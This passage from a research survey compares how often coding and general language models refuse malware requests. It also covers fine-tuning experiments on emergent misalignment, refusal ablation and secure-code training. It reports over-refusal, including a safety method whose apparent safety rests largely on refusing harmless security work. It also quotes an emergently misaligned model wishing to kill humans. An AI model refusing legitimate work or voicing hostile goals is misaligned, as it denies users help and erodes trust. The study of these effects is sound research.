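The coding model looks safer in three of the five pairs and the general model in two, and DeepSeek's models appear in both groups. Even if all five pairs had favoured the same type of model, the result would not have met the usual 5% significance threshold. If code specialisation had no effect and each pair were equally likely to favour either model, all five would agree 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25% of the time.

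Some pairs are also more clearly siblings than others. Meta has documented the shared base of Llama 2 and Code Llama. The names of the DeepSeek and Qwen models suggest that each pair shares a base, but neither survey confirms it. Only the DeepSeek and Llama pairs provide direct evidence about open-weight models, because the PaLM 2 and Qwen-Turbo models are closed.

#### DeepSeek and Qwen in MalwareBench

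The two refusal gaps on MalwareBench are the largest measured, and they are fairly robust. All three judges found that the coding model refused more, by 6 to 13 points for DeepSeek and by 7 to 22 for Qwen. The coding model also refused more in all six categories of malware, though DeepSeek's two models refused at almost the same rate for programs that take a service offline (75.4% and 75.2%).

When the models complied, their answers were about equally useful to an attacker. Li and colleagues scored each answer from 1 to 4 and each refusal as 0, so dividing a model's average score by its compliance rate gives the average score of the answers it didn't refuse. That average was 3.4 for DeepSeek's chat model, 3.3 for its coder, and 3.2 for both Qwen models. The coding models therefore scored lower overall because they refused more often, not because their answers were less useful.

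However, DeepSeek's gap depends heavily on one of the eleven disguises. On requests set inside nested fictional scenes, the chat model refused 32% and the coding model 100%, by every judge's count. A perfect score could mean good training against that disguise, or that a filter or technical fault blocked every answer. Leaving out this disguise shrinks DeepSeek's gap from 10.3 points to 4.5. Qwen's coding model also has a perfect score, on enciphered requests, but leaving those out only reduces its gap from 14.0 points to 11.1.

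The result also depends on which general model is used for comparison. Alibaba offered three general models with the same date label as Qwen-Coder-Turbo, with refusal rates of 44.8% (Turbo), 48.6% (Plus) and 63.2% (Max). The coding model's rate of 58.8% is higher than those of Turbo and Plus but lower than that of Max. Turbo is the natural comparison because of the shared name, but a name is weak evidence of how Alibaba built a closed model.

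#### DeepSeek and PaLM 2 in *Code Red!*

DeepSeek's coding and general models are two places apart in the ranking, a much smaller gap than the ten places between the two versions of Phi-3 Medium. The ranking omits the versions of the DeepSeek models. DeepSeek was merging its coding line into its general one around that time, so the two models may have been closely related, or even the same.

For PaLM 2, the size of the gap depends on which general model is compared. The 32k chat model, which can read longer inputs, came last, but the ordinary chat model came 56th, only seven places below the code-chat model. The code-chat model also appears to have an output filter, which could have affected its ranking, so this comparison can't show that code training made PaLM 2 safer.

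#### Llama 2 and Code Llama in CyberSecEval

Bhatt and colleagues at Meta tested models with 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten types of attack technique. Offensive security specialists wrote sentence fragments, software combined them, and a language model made the results more varied. Each model responded to every prompt three times. A script looked for refusals, and two of Meta's models then judged whether each remaining response would help an attacker. People checked 465 responses and found that 94% of those flagged as helpful to an attacker were helpful, and that 84% of all the helpful responses had been flagged.

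The average compliance rate across seven models, including some of OpenAI's, was 52% or 53% (the paper gives both figures). Code Llama complied more often than Llama 2, which counts against Meta's claim that Code Llama inherits the safety of Llama 2.

Bhatt and colleagues suggest that Code Llama's greater skill lets it comply, and that it may have received less safety training. Their measure can't separate these explanations, because a model that agreed to help but wrote something useless would score as safe. Comparing only outright refusals would have avoided this problem.

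Not every prompt was plainly malicious. Some fragments introduce the user as a security analyst or ask for a "benign" example, and one describes a scan for open services on a network, which is routine work for an administrator. Bhatt and colleagues had no matching set of harmless requests, so some of Llama 2's apparent advantage could be over-refusal.

#### Why Llama 3 doesn't count as Code Llama's sibling

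MalwareBench includes two more comparisons between Code Llama and general Llama models, but the models in each pair don't share a base. Code Llama descends from Llama 2, while the general models are Llama 3 and Llama 3.3. Code Llama 7B refused 48.4% of reworded requests, fewer than the 53.5% that Llama 3 8B refused. At 70 billion parameters, Code Llama refused more than Llama 3.3, 76.9% compared with 40.0%.

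Li and colleagues suspect that the 37-point difference between the 70-billion-parameter models arose because Meta's engineers paid less attention to Llama 3's own refusals once Meta offered Llama Guard, a separate model that screens requests and answers. They have no direct evidence for this, but it illustrates how much a vendor's priorities can change from one generation to the next. Counting the two models as a pair would instead attribute the difference to code training.

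### McNemar's test

The published tables give each model's overall rate, but a tester who has the individual responses can do better. Suppose two siblings receive the same 500 prompts, with these invented results:

| | Coding model refuses | Coding model complies |
|---|---|---|
| General model refuses | 300 | 60 |
| General model complies | 25 | 115 |

The general model refuses 360 prompts (72%) and the coding model 325 (65%), a gap of 7 points. On 415 prompts, the models do the same thing, so those prompts say nothing about which model is stricter. McNemar's test uses only the 85 on which they differ. If *b* is the number that only the general model refuses and *c* the number that only the coding model refuses, then

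χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (60 − 25)² / (60 + 25) ≈ 14.4.

If the two models were equally strict, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, and χ² would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time and 14.4 less than 0.02% of the time. Treating the results as coming from two separate sets of prompts would give a χ² of only 5.7. Pairing the results by prompt also narrows the 95% confidence interval for the gap from 1–13 points to 3–11 points.

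MalwareBench's tables don't include *b* and *c* for DeepSeek's models, but the overall refusal rates imply that χ² is at least about 38. The coding model refused about 362 more of the 3,520 prompts than the chat model did. For that difference, χ² is smallest when the models disagree as often as possible, which here would mean that they never refused the same prompt.

That figure assumes the prompts are independent, but they are 320 requests, each disguised in eleven ways. If the eleven versions of a request carried no more information than one, the lower limit would fall to 38 / 11, or about 3.5, just short of significance. However, two sibling models very likely refuse some of the same prompts, so the difference is probably not due to the choice of requests. The test can't rule out that a filter or a fault produced the perfect score.

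#### Why one significant pair says little about coding models

McNemar's test treats the 500 prompts as a sample of all the prompts someone might have written. A significant result means the same two models would probably differ on new prompts. It doesn't show whether another vendor's coding model would differ from its general counterpart in the same way, because the test includes only one pair of models.

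To estimate the average gap across vendors, researchers need several pairs. Let *τ* be the standard deviation of the true gaps from one vendor to another, *s* the sampling error in each measured gap, and *k* the number of pairs. The standard error of the average gap is

√[(*τ*² + *s*²) / *k*].

In the invented example, *s* is about 1.8 points. If *τ* is 10 points, the standard error from a single pair is about 10.2, so the observed 7-point gap is compatible with an average gap from −13 to +27. Using 50,000 prompts instead of 500 would reduce the standard error only to 10.0. Testing sibling pairs from 16 vendors on the original 500 prompts would reduce it to about 2.5 and the margin of error to about 5 points.

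One pair isn't enough to estimate *τ*, and the published pairs add little information. Only two of them have gaps in percentage points, and both gaps were measured with the same prompts and judges, so a quirk of MalwareBench could have produced both.

### Size within the Qwen2.5-Coder series

The Qwen2.5-Coder models allow a different controlled comparison because they share a vendor, a specialisation and a generation, and differ mainly in size, although each size has its own base model. Zhou and colleagues tested five sizes on MOCHA's two sets of 200 prompts and on the older RMCBench. The last column gives the average share of tasks solved on two programming benchmarks.

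| Parameters | Refused, mixed malware | Refused, logic bombs | Refused, RMCBench | Programming tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.0% | 5.5% | 16.0% | 50.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 15.5% | 13.0% | 24.6% | 60.0% |
| 3 billion | 38.0% | 26.0% | 40.6% | 72.5% |
| 7 billion | 43.0% | 26.0% | 51.2% | 76.0% |
| 14 billion | 60.0% | 38.0% | 66.4% | 80.1% |

In a linear fit, the average refusal rate across the two MOCHA sets rises by about 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. On the log-odds scale, the coefficient is about 1.6, so the odds of refusal rise roughly fivefold. The evidence for an increase is weaker between 3 and 7 billion parameters, where the average rises by only 2.5 points, well within sampling error for 400 prompts, and the refusal rate for logic bombs doesn't change.

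Even the smallest model refuses AdvBench's openly harmful coding requests, so the ability to recognise less direct harmful requests seems to be what improves with size. The programming scores fit this explanation, since the models that refuse more also understand code better. But size and skill rise together in this series, so their effects can't be separated.

In MalwareBench, by contrast, the refusal rate fell between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The two largest drops, about 25 points each, came on enciphered requests and requests in rare languages, where judges may have mistaken the smaller model's confused answers for refusals. Such mistakes can't explain the whole fall, because the larger model's refusal rate was still about 8 points lower without those two disguises. Neither survey tested both the 14- and 32-billion models, so refusals might also peak somewhere in between. The MOCHA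 results are good evidence that size matters among small Qwen coding models, but not that the same trend continues in larger ones.

### Aligned and refusal-ablated models

The coding pairs above all involve models from 2024 or earlier. *Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared two newer models, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, each with a refusal-ablated copy that someone else had altered to weaken its refusals. The models in each pair share more than models built from the same base usually do. They have the same pretraining, instruction data and safety training, and differ mainly in the later alteration.

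The researchers also used the same prompts, serving software, settings and scoring for both models in a pair, and ran them locally without outside filters. Because they used public copies instead of making the alterations themselves, they can't rule out side effects on skills other than refusing, and they say the design doesn't fully isolate alignment.

All the tasks were defensive. The models had to decide whether code was vulnerable, name the type of weakness, find the vulnerable lines and the root cause, and write a patch. Each request came in three wordings: an ordinary code review, a review that the user said was authorised, and a review phrased in security terms such as "exploitability". The study measures how much refusal training hinders defenders. It includes no malicious requests, so it can't show how much the training hinders attackers.

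On the simpler tasks, ablation reduced performance slightly or not at all. In the initial tests, both Gemma models gave usable answers about 97% of the time. The aligned Gemma correctly judged whether code was vulnerable in 58.4% of cases and its ablated copy in 57.2%, while the ablated Qwen scored 56.8% and the aligned one 55.7%. In a larger test of finding vulnerable lines, the ablated copies did better in both families, though none of the models was accurate enough to be trusted to find the flaw unaided. The ablated Gemma's first guess was right 10.1% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the aligned model, and the ablated Qwen's was right 7.0% of the time, compared with 4.1%.

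The gap was much larger for patching Java programs. Li, Qiu and colleagues tested only Gemma on this, using 59 real vulnerabilities, each presented in the three wordings, for a total of 177 tasks.

| Stage reached | Aligned Gemma | Refusal-ablated Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Usable patch | 29.9% | 67.8% |
| Patch applies to the program | 24.9% | 65.0% |
| Patched program compiles | 9.0% | 32.8% |
| Known attack no longer works | 1.7% | 6.8% |
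| All checks pass | 2 of 177 | 6 of 177 |

The ablated model clearly produced more patches that a developer could try, but the study doesn't establish that it repaired more programs. In McNemar's test for usable patches, χ² would be at least 26 however the two models' successes overlapped, and still above 8 if the three wordings of each task counted as one. For repaired programs, in the last row, the models disagreed on at most eight tasks, six in favour of the ablated copy and two against. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 29% of the time.

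The wording of the request accounts for most of the gap in usable patches. With the ordinary wording, the aligned Gemma produced 32 usable patches out of 59 and the ablated copy produced 40. The aligned model's total fell to 13 when the user said the review was authorised, and to 8 when the request used security terms. The statement of permission seems to have made the aligned model less likely to help, but the count doesn't distinguish outright refusals from answers without a workable patch, so it isn't certain that the model was refusing.

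When the request used ordinary wording instead of security language, the aligned Gemma also completed more repairs than the ablated copy: 2 to 1 in Java and, in further tests, 6 to 5 in Python and 7 to 4 in C and C++. The totals were 15 and 10 out of 195 tasks, too few successes to show that the aligned model is better. But the ablated copy's advantage in Java doesn't seem to come from greater skill at repair, since it had no such advantage with ordinary wording.

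## What fine-tuning experiments show about code training and safety

Sibling models released by the same vendor can still differ in training that the vendor never described. In a fine-tuning experiment, researchers measure a model's behaviour, train it further on data they have chosen, and measure it again. The vendor, size, architecture and all earlier training stay the same, so the two versions differ only in the training the researchers added.

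One such comparison isn't enough, because any further training changes a model. If a model behaves worse after training on insecure code, the flaws might be responsible, or the same thing might have happened with any code. Researchers therefore train a second copy on matching code without the flaws. Let *M*₀ be the rate of harmful answers before training, *M*ᵢ the rate after insecure code, and *M*ₛ the rate after secure code. The effect of the flaws is then

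(*M*ᵢ − *M*₀) − (*M*ₛ − *M*₀) = *M*ᵢ − *M*ₛ.

The effect of harmless code training is *M*ₛ − *M*₀, the measurement after that training minus the measurement before it. This effect is more relevant to coding models than the effect of training on flawed code, because vendors don't set out to train them on flawed code. However, the best-known experiment was designed to measure the effect of flawed code.

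### Whether harmless code weakens refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) places that work in a line of research showing that even narrow or apparently harmless training data can erode safety behaviour a model has learned. Programming data is an obvious candidate for this effect because it consists almost entirely of requests followed by helpful answers.

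A later experiment with code gave a similar result. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) trained a general 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with ProSec, a method for teaching models to write secure code. On CyberSecEval's requests for help with cyberattacks, a language-model judge rated 99.1% of the original model's responses safe, but only 82.5% after ProSec, although the training was meant to make the model safer.

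Training that keeps rewarding good code may also make a model more likely to supply code when it shouldn't. But the safe share didn't drop on a second set of malicious prompts, which came from university teams attacking another model. It was 96.1% before ProSec and 96.7% after. SafeCoder, an older method with the same aim, didn't lower the safe share on either set. So training on secure code can weaken refusals, but this seems to depend on the method and on how testers phrase the requests.

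### Emergent misalignment

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) examines whether training a model on insecure code could affect its behavior in conversations unrelated to code. The training set contained 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw the request didn't ask for and the answer didn't mention. For example, the code might let outsiders run commands on a database or let anyone change a file.

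After training, the researchers asked the model eight open questions, none of them about code, and a language-model judge scored each response for alignment and coherence. A response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish. In one example, a user asks the model to name a wish, and the response is to kill humans who are dangerous to it.

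According to Drake and Eberstadt, about 20% of GPT-4o's responses and about 50% of the later GPT-4.1's were misaligned after this training. The figure for the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct was 4.7%. Betley and colleagues called the result emergent misalignment because the harmful behaviour extends far beyond the narrow task in the training data.

The experiments used two controls. One paired the same kind of coding request with secure answers. The other, the educational control, kept the insecure answers but had the user ask for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as testing a security scanner. Giordani (2025) reports in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that neither control produced broad misalignment.

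The educational control shows that flawed code alone doesn't cause the effect. The model has to learn to give flawed code to someone who asked for ordinary help. Giordani calculated the gradient for individual examples from both sets, which is the direction in which an example would push the model's parameters. Examples from the same set tended to push in similar directions, while examples from different sets often pushed in unrelated or opposite directions, even though their answers were identical. Differences in how the requests are worded could explain some of this, but Giordani notes that the requests are similar in length and format.

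This matters for coding models because the public code that vendors train on contains many security flaws. A file in a repository doesn't show an assistant misleading a user, because it isn't an answer to a request. The educational control gives some reason to think that such files would teach a model to write insecure code without making it hostile in conversation, but none of the experiments here tests this directly.

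#### What the experiment shows about coding models

Giordani reports that the Qwen coding model was one of the two models in which the effect was most pronounced, but GPT-4o, a general model, had a rate four times as high. A fairer way to test whether specialising in code makes a model more susceptible is to compare the Qwen model with general open-weight models, and Drake and Eberstadt's results allow a rough comparison.

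Researchers repeated Betley and colleagues' training on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and found that 6.6% of its coherent responses were misaligned (95% confidence interval 4.3% to 10.1%). These misaligned responses made up 4.8% of all responses, including incoherent ones. The researchers also trained the general Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same insecure code. Its rate was 3.4% of all responses in their main experiment and 5.1% in another run with the same settings. The coding model's 4.8% falls between these two rates.

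The two models used different prompt formats, however, and that can matter as much as the choice of model. Drake and Eberstadt trained the general model with plain text prompts. When they tested it, 4.8% of its responses to plain prompts were misaligned, compared with 2.1% in Qwen's usual chat format. Coding models also tend to answer ordinary questions with code, which leaves fewer opinions to judge for misalignment. This is partly why Drake and Eberstadt chose the general models for their main experiment.

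These results give no good evidence that coding models are more prone to emergent misalignment than general ones, or that code training causes it. In the secure-code control, the general model was fine-tuned on 6,000 programming answers and gave misaligned responses only about 0.1% of the time. This is reassuring about conversation on unrelated topics, but the eight questions don't test whether the model still refuses to write malware.

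#### Low-rank and full fine-tuning

Betley and colleagues trained the Qwen coding model with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter. LoRA leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. If *W* is one of the model's tables of numbers, with *d* rows and *d* columns, the tuned model uses

*W*′ = *W* + *s* · *BA*,

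where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *d* columns, and *s* is a fixed scaling factor. The number *r* is the rank. For a table with 5,000 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 25 million numbers. LoRA adjusts 320,000 at rank 32, and 10,000 at rank 1.

Drake and Eberstadt compared the two methods using the same insecure code, starting from both the base and the instruction-tuned versions of general Qwen2.5-32B. They trained each combination four times with different random seeds. The last column shows each rate minus the rate for a copy trained the same way on secure code, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

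| Starting model | Method | Misaligned after insecure code | Difference from secure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | LoRA, rank 32 | 3.41% | +3.31 points (0.84 to 6.28) |
| Base | LoRA, rank 32 | 1.84% | +1.41 points (0.47 to 2.78) |
| Instruction-tuned | Full | 0.34% | +0.16 points (−0.06 to 0.47) |
| Base | Full | 0.06% | −0.03 points (−0.28 to 0.16) |

Full fine-tuning barely produced the effect, and within LoRA the effect shrank as the rank rose. The misaligned share fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. A higher rank didn't simply make the training less effective, because the models tended to write insecure code more often as the rank rose, though this trend was noisy.

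Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that low-rank LoRA has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill. It takes less capacity to strengthen the model's existing general tendency to play a harmful character, which also produces insecure code. With more parameters to adjust, training can build the narrow skill without strengthening that tendency. Measurements of the model's internal activity fit this explanation. Drake and Eberstadt identified the direction in which this activity differs between misaligned and aligned responses. LoRA on insecure code moved the model along that direction, while full fine-tuning moved it slightly the other way. Adding the direction to a related model not trained on the insecure code raised its rate of misaligned responses to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction of the same strength.

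Drake and Eberstadt tested whether full fine-tuning only hid the misalignment, since a model trained this way answers most questions with code and has few opportunities to express an opinion. They prompted the coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, to reason in words first. This raised the share of prose answers from 26% to about 90%, but no more than 1.8% of the coherent ones were misaligned. Across all four prompt formats they tried, 5 of 385 coherent answers were misaligned. The coding model thus behaved much like the general one under both methods.

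Full fine-tuning can still cause misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt used it to train the instruction-tuned general model on bad medical advice, 22% of its responses to the eight questions were misaligned, compared with 1% after good medical advice. They also cite a study of GPT-4o by Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the AgentHarm results, in which full fine-tuning on incorrect code caused emergent misalignment only when about 75% of the examples were incorrect. For health advice, about 25% was enough. Flawed code seems to be a fairly weak cause of misalignment compared with openly harmful text.

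The effect of LoRA also depends on model size. In Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, fine-tuning on insecure code led to misaligned responses at most about 2% of the time at any rank. The large effect at rank 1 appeared only in the model with 32 billion parameters. All of these results come from one model family, and Drake and Eberstadt ran some of the experiments only once.

#### Lost alignment or a new character

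Giordani proposes instead that training on insecure code removes the effects of earlier safety training, so the base model's behaviour returns. He compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and a copy of the instruction-tuned model trained on insecure code. The base model and the insecure-code copy gave the violent wish quoted above similar, fairly high probabilities, while the instruction-tuned model gave it a much lower one. When completing the phrase "I wish I could", the instruction-tuned model favoured words such as "help", and the other two were more likely than it was to use words such as "control" and "erase".

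Drake and Eberstadt tested this idea by measuring how far each of their tuned models had moved back towards the base model, using a cosine that would be −1 for a move straight back. The cosine was between −0.75 and −0.80 for every copy of the instruction-tuned model, whether they had used secure or insecure code, LoRA or full fine-tuning. If losing earlier alignment were enough to cause emergent misalignment, all four kinds of copy should have shown it, but only the one trained on insecure code with LoRA did. Giordani's account also doesn't explain why LoRA on insecure code made the base model more misaligned, since that model had no alignment training to lose.

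The two accounts may explain different things. Giordani's account doesn't explain the violent answers, but the movement it describes does occur, even with harmless code. If refusals depend on what a model learned after the base stage, code training that moves an aligned model back towards its base could weaken them without making the model hostile. That would fit both Qi and colleagues' finding and the ProSec result. To test this, researchers would need to give malicious requests to the copies trained on secure code.

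Small changes to the training can prevent emergent misalignment. One method, inoculation, adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, much as the educational control does. In Drake and Eberstadt's test, it reduced misaligned responses from 4.75% to zero, and the model's code became more coherent. Pushing a model away from the harmful character during training can backfire. When they did this while training a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, misaligned responses rose from 24% to 50%, apparently because the training overcompensated.

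### Training on comments and testing the code

*SoK*, a survey of security research on AI for code by Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), includes an experiment in the reverse direction. They fine-tuned models on text unrelated to programming and checked whether the models' code became less secure. They used a general model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. One training set contained 2,000 toxic online comments and the other 2,000 harmless ones of similar length. All the tuning used LoRA, with varying ranks, learning rates and numbers of passes through the data. The paper reports 17 model variants, but its results table lists 16 tuned models and the two originals.

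Each model then attempted HumanEval's Python tasks five times, and two automatic tools searched the code for problems. Wu and colleagues report relative increases in vulnerabilities of 16% after tuning with harmless comments and 34% after tuning with toxic ones. For Llama, the measured rate was 14.4% before tuning and between 18.4% and 20.3% after tuning with toxic comments.

Most of what the paper counts as vulnerabilities may not be security flaws. Its vulnerability rate combines findings from Bandit, a security scanner, and Pylint, which mainly looks for programming errors and poor style. Wu and colleagues switched off several Pylint warnings unrelated to security, but Pylint still supplied most of the total. The apparent harm from toxic comments in Llama comes almost entirely from Pylint's findings. Bandit's rate alone was 0.95% after toxic comments and 1.20% after harmless ones with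 the lighter training, and 2.74% and 2.68% with the heavier training.

Another problem with the Qwen results is that the original coding model solved only 15.85% of the HumanEval tasks on the first attempt, although Alibaba reports 92.7% for the same model. Zhou and colleagues measured 89.0% even for the smaller 14-billion-parameter version. The most likely explanation is a fault in how Wu and colleagues prompted the model or extracted its code, and mostly broken programs are a poor basis for measuring security. The differences between toxic and harmless comments were also significant in only one of the four matched Qwen pairs. Each of those tests compared repeated outputs from two tuned models, so it can't show whether retraining on the same data would give the same result.

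Wu and colleagues conclude that general models are more fragile, and they suggest that Qwen's specialised code training protects it. They base this on how much worse the models did after toxic comments than after harmless ones, which was 27.3% for Llama and 9.5% for Qwen. Comparing the tuned models with the originals gives a different picture:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
|---|---|---|
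| Average increase after harmless comments | 6% | 27% |
| Average increase after toxic comments | 35% | 46% |

The coding model's rate rose more with both harmless and toxic comments. It looked robust only because harmless comments had already raised its rate, which left a smaller gap between the two kinds of comment. Averaging the two models' rates reproduces the published 16% for harmless comments but gives 40% for toxic ones. The published figure for toxic comments is 34%, which is close to Llama's rate alone.

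The experiment also has no copy of the model trained on code, so readers can't tell whether the harm to the model's code comes from training on text or from any small, careless round of fine-tuning. The result is a good reason to check code quality after any fine-tuning, but it is weak evidence on whether specialising in code protects security.

### Safety training that keeps coding ability

Other experiments have tried to improve a model's safety without harming its programming ability. Zhou and colleagues tried this with nine of the models in their MOCHA survey, seven coding models from Alibaba and DeepSeek and two general Llama models. They trained each with LoRA on about 10,000 malicious prompts, mixed with 10,000 ordinary coding tasks so that the model wouldn't forget how to program. The training covered twelve families of malware but left out logic bombs, which they kept for testing.

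All nine models refused more malicious requests after fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues report a largest gain of 36 percentage points, but their table shows a gain of 37.0 points on one test set, where DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B's refusal rate on mixed malware rose from 5.0% to 42.0%. Averaged over the two test sets, the gains range from 16.7 to 31.2 points. The models also refused more requests for logic bombs, by 15.5 to 33.0 points, so they had learned more than a list of forbidden programs. On RMCBench, the average gain was 28.1 points.

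Zhou and colleagues compared each tuned model with the original model alone and with the original model given the safety system prompt from their survey. The prompt alone raised refusals by only 3.5 points on average, so the training had a much larger effect.

The coding models gained 24.8 points on average and the two Llama models 26.8, which suggests that specialising in code doesn't make a model resistant to safety training. The training did little harm to programming ability. The largest drop in the average score on two coding benchmarks was 3.9 points, for the smallest Qwen model, and Llama 3.1 8B's average rose by 3.3 points.

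Zhou and colleagues gave every model the same safety data, so their experiment also shows how much vendors' own choices could matter. Before tuning, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B refused 3.8% of the requests and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B refused 34.5%. One round of training raised the DeepSeek model to 35.0%, about the same as the untuned Qwen model, which has over five times as many parameters. Among three tuned models of similar size, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B refused 41.3%, Llama 3.1 8B refused 51.0% and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B refused 53.5%. Across all nine tuned models, refusal rates ranged from 30.0% to 79.8%, with the largest Qwen model highest. Size, or something else in the original models, therefore still mattered when the safety data was the same.

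The experiments didn't measure over-refusal. Their coding benchmarks contain plainly harmless problems, so a tuned model could do well on them and still refuse a security engineer who asks for a port scanner. In one example, a tuned model helps with harmless steps and declines only when the conversation becomes openly malicious, but a few examples can't show how often tuned models over-refuse.

#### PurpCode

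Liu and colleagues did measure over-refusal. PurpCode comes from the same University of Illinois competition team as MOCHA, including many of the same people, so it isn't an independent check on the earlier results. Its main model, PurpCode-32B, started from the general Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rather than a coding model. The project shows that a general model can be trained to code more safely, but it doesn't show whether a model already specialised in code would respond in the same way.

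The training had two stages. First, the model learned from examples of reasoning through the relevant security rules before answering. Then, in reinforcement learning, automatic checks scored its responses on whether the code worked, whether a security scanner found flaws, whether the response helped an attacker, and whether the model had refused a harmless question. Liu and colleagues noticed that a model could get a perfect security score by writing no code, so on the tasks meant to teach secure coding, they gave full reward only for secure code and 0.8 for a refusal.

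The PurpCode paper compared PurpCode-32B with Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, all with the same safety system prompt. On CodeLMSec, a test of whether models write vulnerable code, 94.8% of PurpCode's answers were secure, compared with 78.1% for the next best model. The models were much closer on requests for help with cyberattacks, where all six gave safe responses at least 96.8% of the time. PurpCode also answered 92.7% of harmless security requests that look suspicious, more than both Qwen3 models but slightly less than DeepSeek-R1 (94.0%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (96.1%). All five competitors date from 2025, so the ranking is now out of date.

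The other models differ from PurpCode in nearly every respect, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training. Liu and colleagues isolated it in a smaller experiment by applying PurpCode, SafeCoder and ProSec to the same general 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

| Measure | Original | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to requests for help with cyberattacks | 99.1% | 99.5% | 82.5% | 96.2% |
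| Secure code, CodeLMSec | 39.6% | 97.9% | 52.1% | 98.4% |
| Code both secure and working, CWEval | 48.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Harmless security requests answered | 90.1% | 26.3% | 94.3% | 97.9% |
| Programming tasks solved, HumanEval+ | 79.9% | 48.8% | 82.3% | 82.4% |

A test like MOCHA's could miss the drawbacks of SafeCoder training. After this training, the model scored very well on CodeLMSec but appropriately answered only about a quarter of harmless security requests and solved far fewer programming tasks. Liu and colleagues conclude that its apparent safety depends largely on refusing. Their judge also counted irrelevant replies as unanswered, so some of the failures may not be refusals.

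PurpCode avoided that problem, and the model became more willing to answer harmless requests. Its gain in secure code is harder to interpret. The score on CodeLMSec rose by almost 59 points, but the score on CWEval, which requires code to work as well as be secure, rose by only 4. All the CWEval scores are multiples of 4%, which suggests the test has about 25 tasks, so the gain may be a single extra task. The original model already responded safely to nearly all requests for help with cyberattacks. PurpCode did so slightly less often, which shows that training for both secure code and safe responses doesn't necessarily improve both.

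### From experiments to vendors' models

Most of these experiments reverse the order in which vendors train coding models, so they don't directly show how released models came to behave as they do. Qi and colleagues, Betley and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues all started with models already trained as assistants, then fine-tuned them on narrow data. Meta and Alibaba did most of their code training on base models, which had no reliable refusal behavior for that training to weaken, and trained them as assistants afterwards.

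Drake and Eberstadt also used LoRA to fine-tune base models on insecure code, which is closer to the order vendors follow, and the effect was again small. But a vendor would then instruction-tune the model, and some evidence suggests that later training can repair the damage. Drake and Eberstadt report that Wang and colleagues realigned a misaligned model with a small amount of corrective fine-tuning. MOCHA's results also fit, because safety tuning raised refusal rates in all seven coding models after their code training was finished. A coding model that rarely refuses may therefore have received too little safety training, whatever effect its code training had.

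Some code training comes after a model has begun to learn from instructions. In the last round of training for Qwen2.5-Coder, for example, Alibaba rewarded code that passed its tests. If earlier examples had taught the model to refuse, a final round devoted largely to working code could have weakened that tendency, as ProSec seems to have done. Hui and colleagues published no refusal rates before and after that round, so outsiders can't check whether this happened.

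Scale is another obstacle. Wu and colleagues' toxic comments contain about 144,000 tokens, while Qwen2.5-Coder's additional pretraining used 5.5 trillion, about 38 million times as many. A model may also learn something from a small dataset in which every answer is flawed that it doesn't learn from a huge mixture of good and bad code. Training on trillions of tokens also normally changes all of a model's parameters, the method that produced hardly any emergent misalignment from insecure code in Drake and Eberstadt's experiments.

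The experiments apply more directly to fine-tuning after release. A company that adapts an instruction-tuned coding model to its own software starts with an aligned model, uses a small dataset and will often choose LoRA because it takes less compute. Researchers saw safety change under similar conditions. The vendor's published refusal rate was measured before that adaptation, so the company would need to measure refusals again on its own copy.

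## Security flaws in code written for ordinary requests

A developer who asks only for login pages or invoice scripts can learn little from a model's refusal rate about the code it will return. Audits of generated code estimate how often it works and is free of security flaws, and some compare coding models with general ones.

### How an audit works

An audit starts with a task that a model can solve safely or unsafely, such as writing a page that looks up a customer by name. Auditors usually don't mention security in the request, because they want to see what the model does unprompted. The model writes one or more programs for each task. Careful auditors then run functional tests to check that the page finds the right customer. Auditors also look for vulnerabilities and classify them using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that numbers each type of flaw.

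The easiest way to look for vulnerabilities is static analysis, in which programs such as CodeQL and Bandit compare code with rules for known flaws without running it. *SPLASH* (2026) explains that these programs are good at flagging dangerous code that is present, such as a database query built directly from user input, but that a missing check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match. For example, a page that shows anyone's orders to any visitor may have no suspicious lines, because the flaw is that it never checks whether the visitor is allowed to see them.

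Auditors can also run the program and attack it. A successful exploit proves that the flaw is real, and it can reveal a missing check as easily as a faulty line. But exploits find only the flaws that somebody wrote an attack for, and they work only if the program runs. A third option is to have a language model read the code. *SECODEPLT*, a benchmark for code-writing models, argues that such judgments, like rule-based detection, are less precise than tests that run the code.

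### Broken code that passes a scanner

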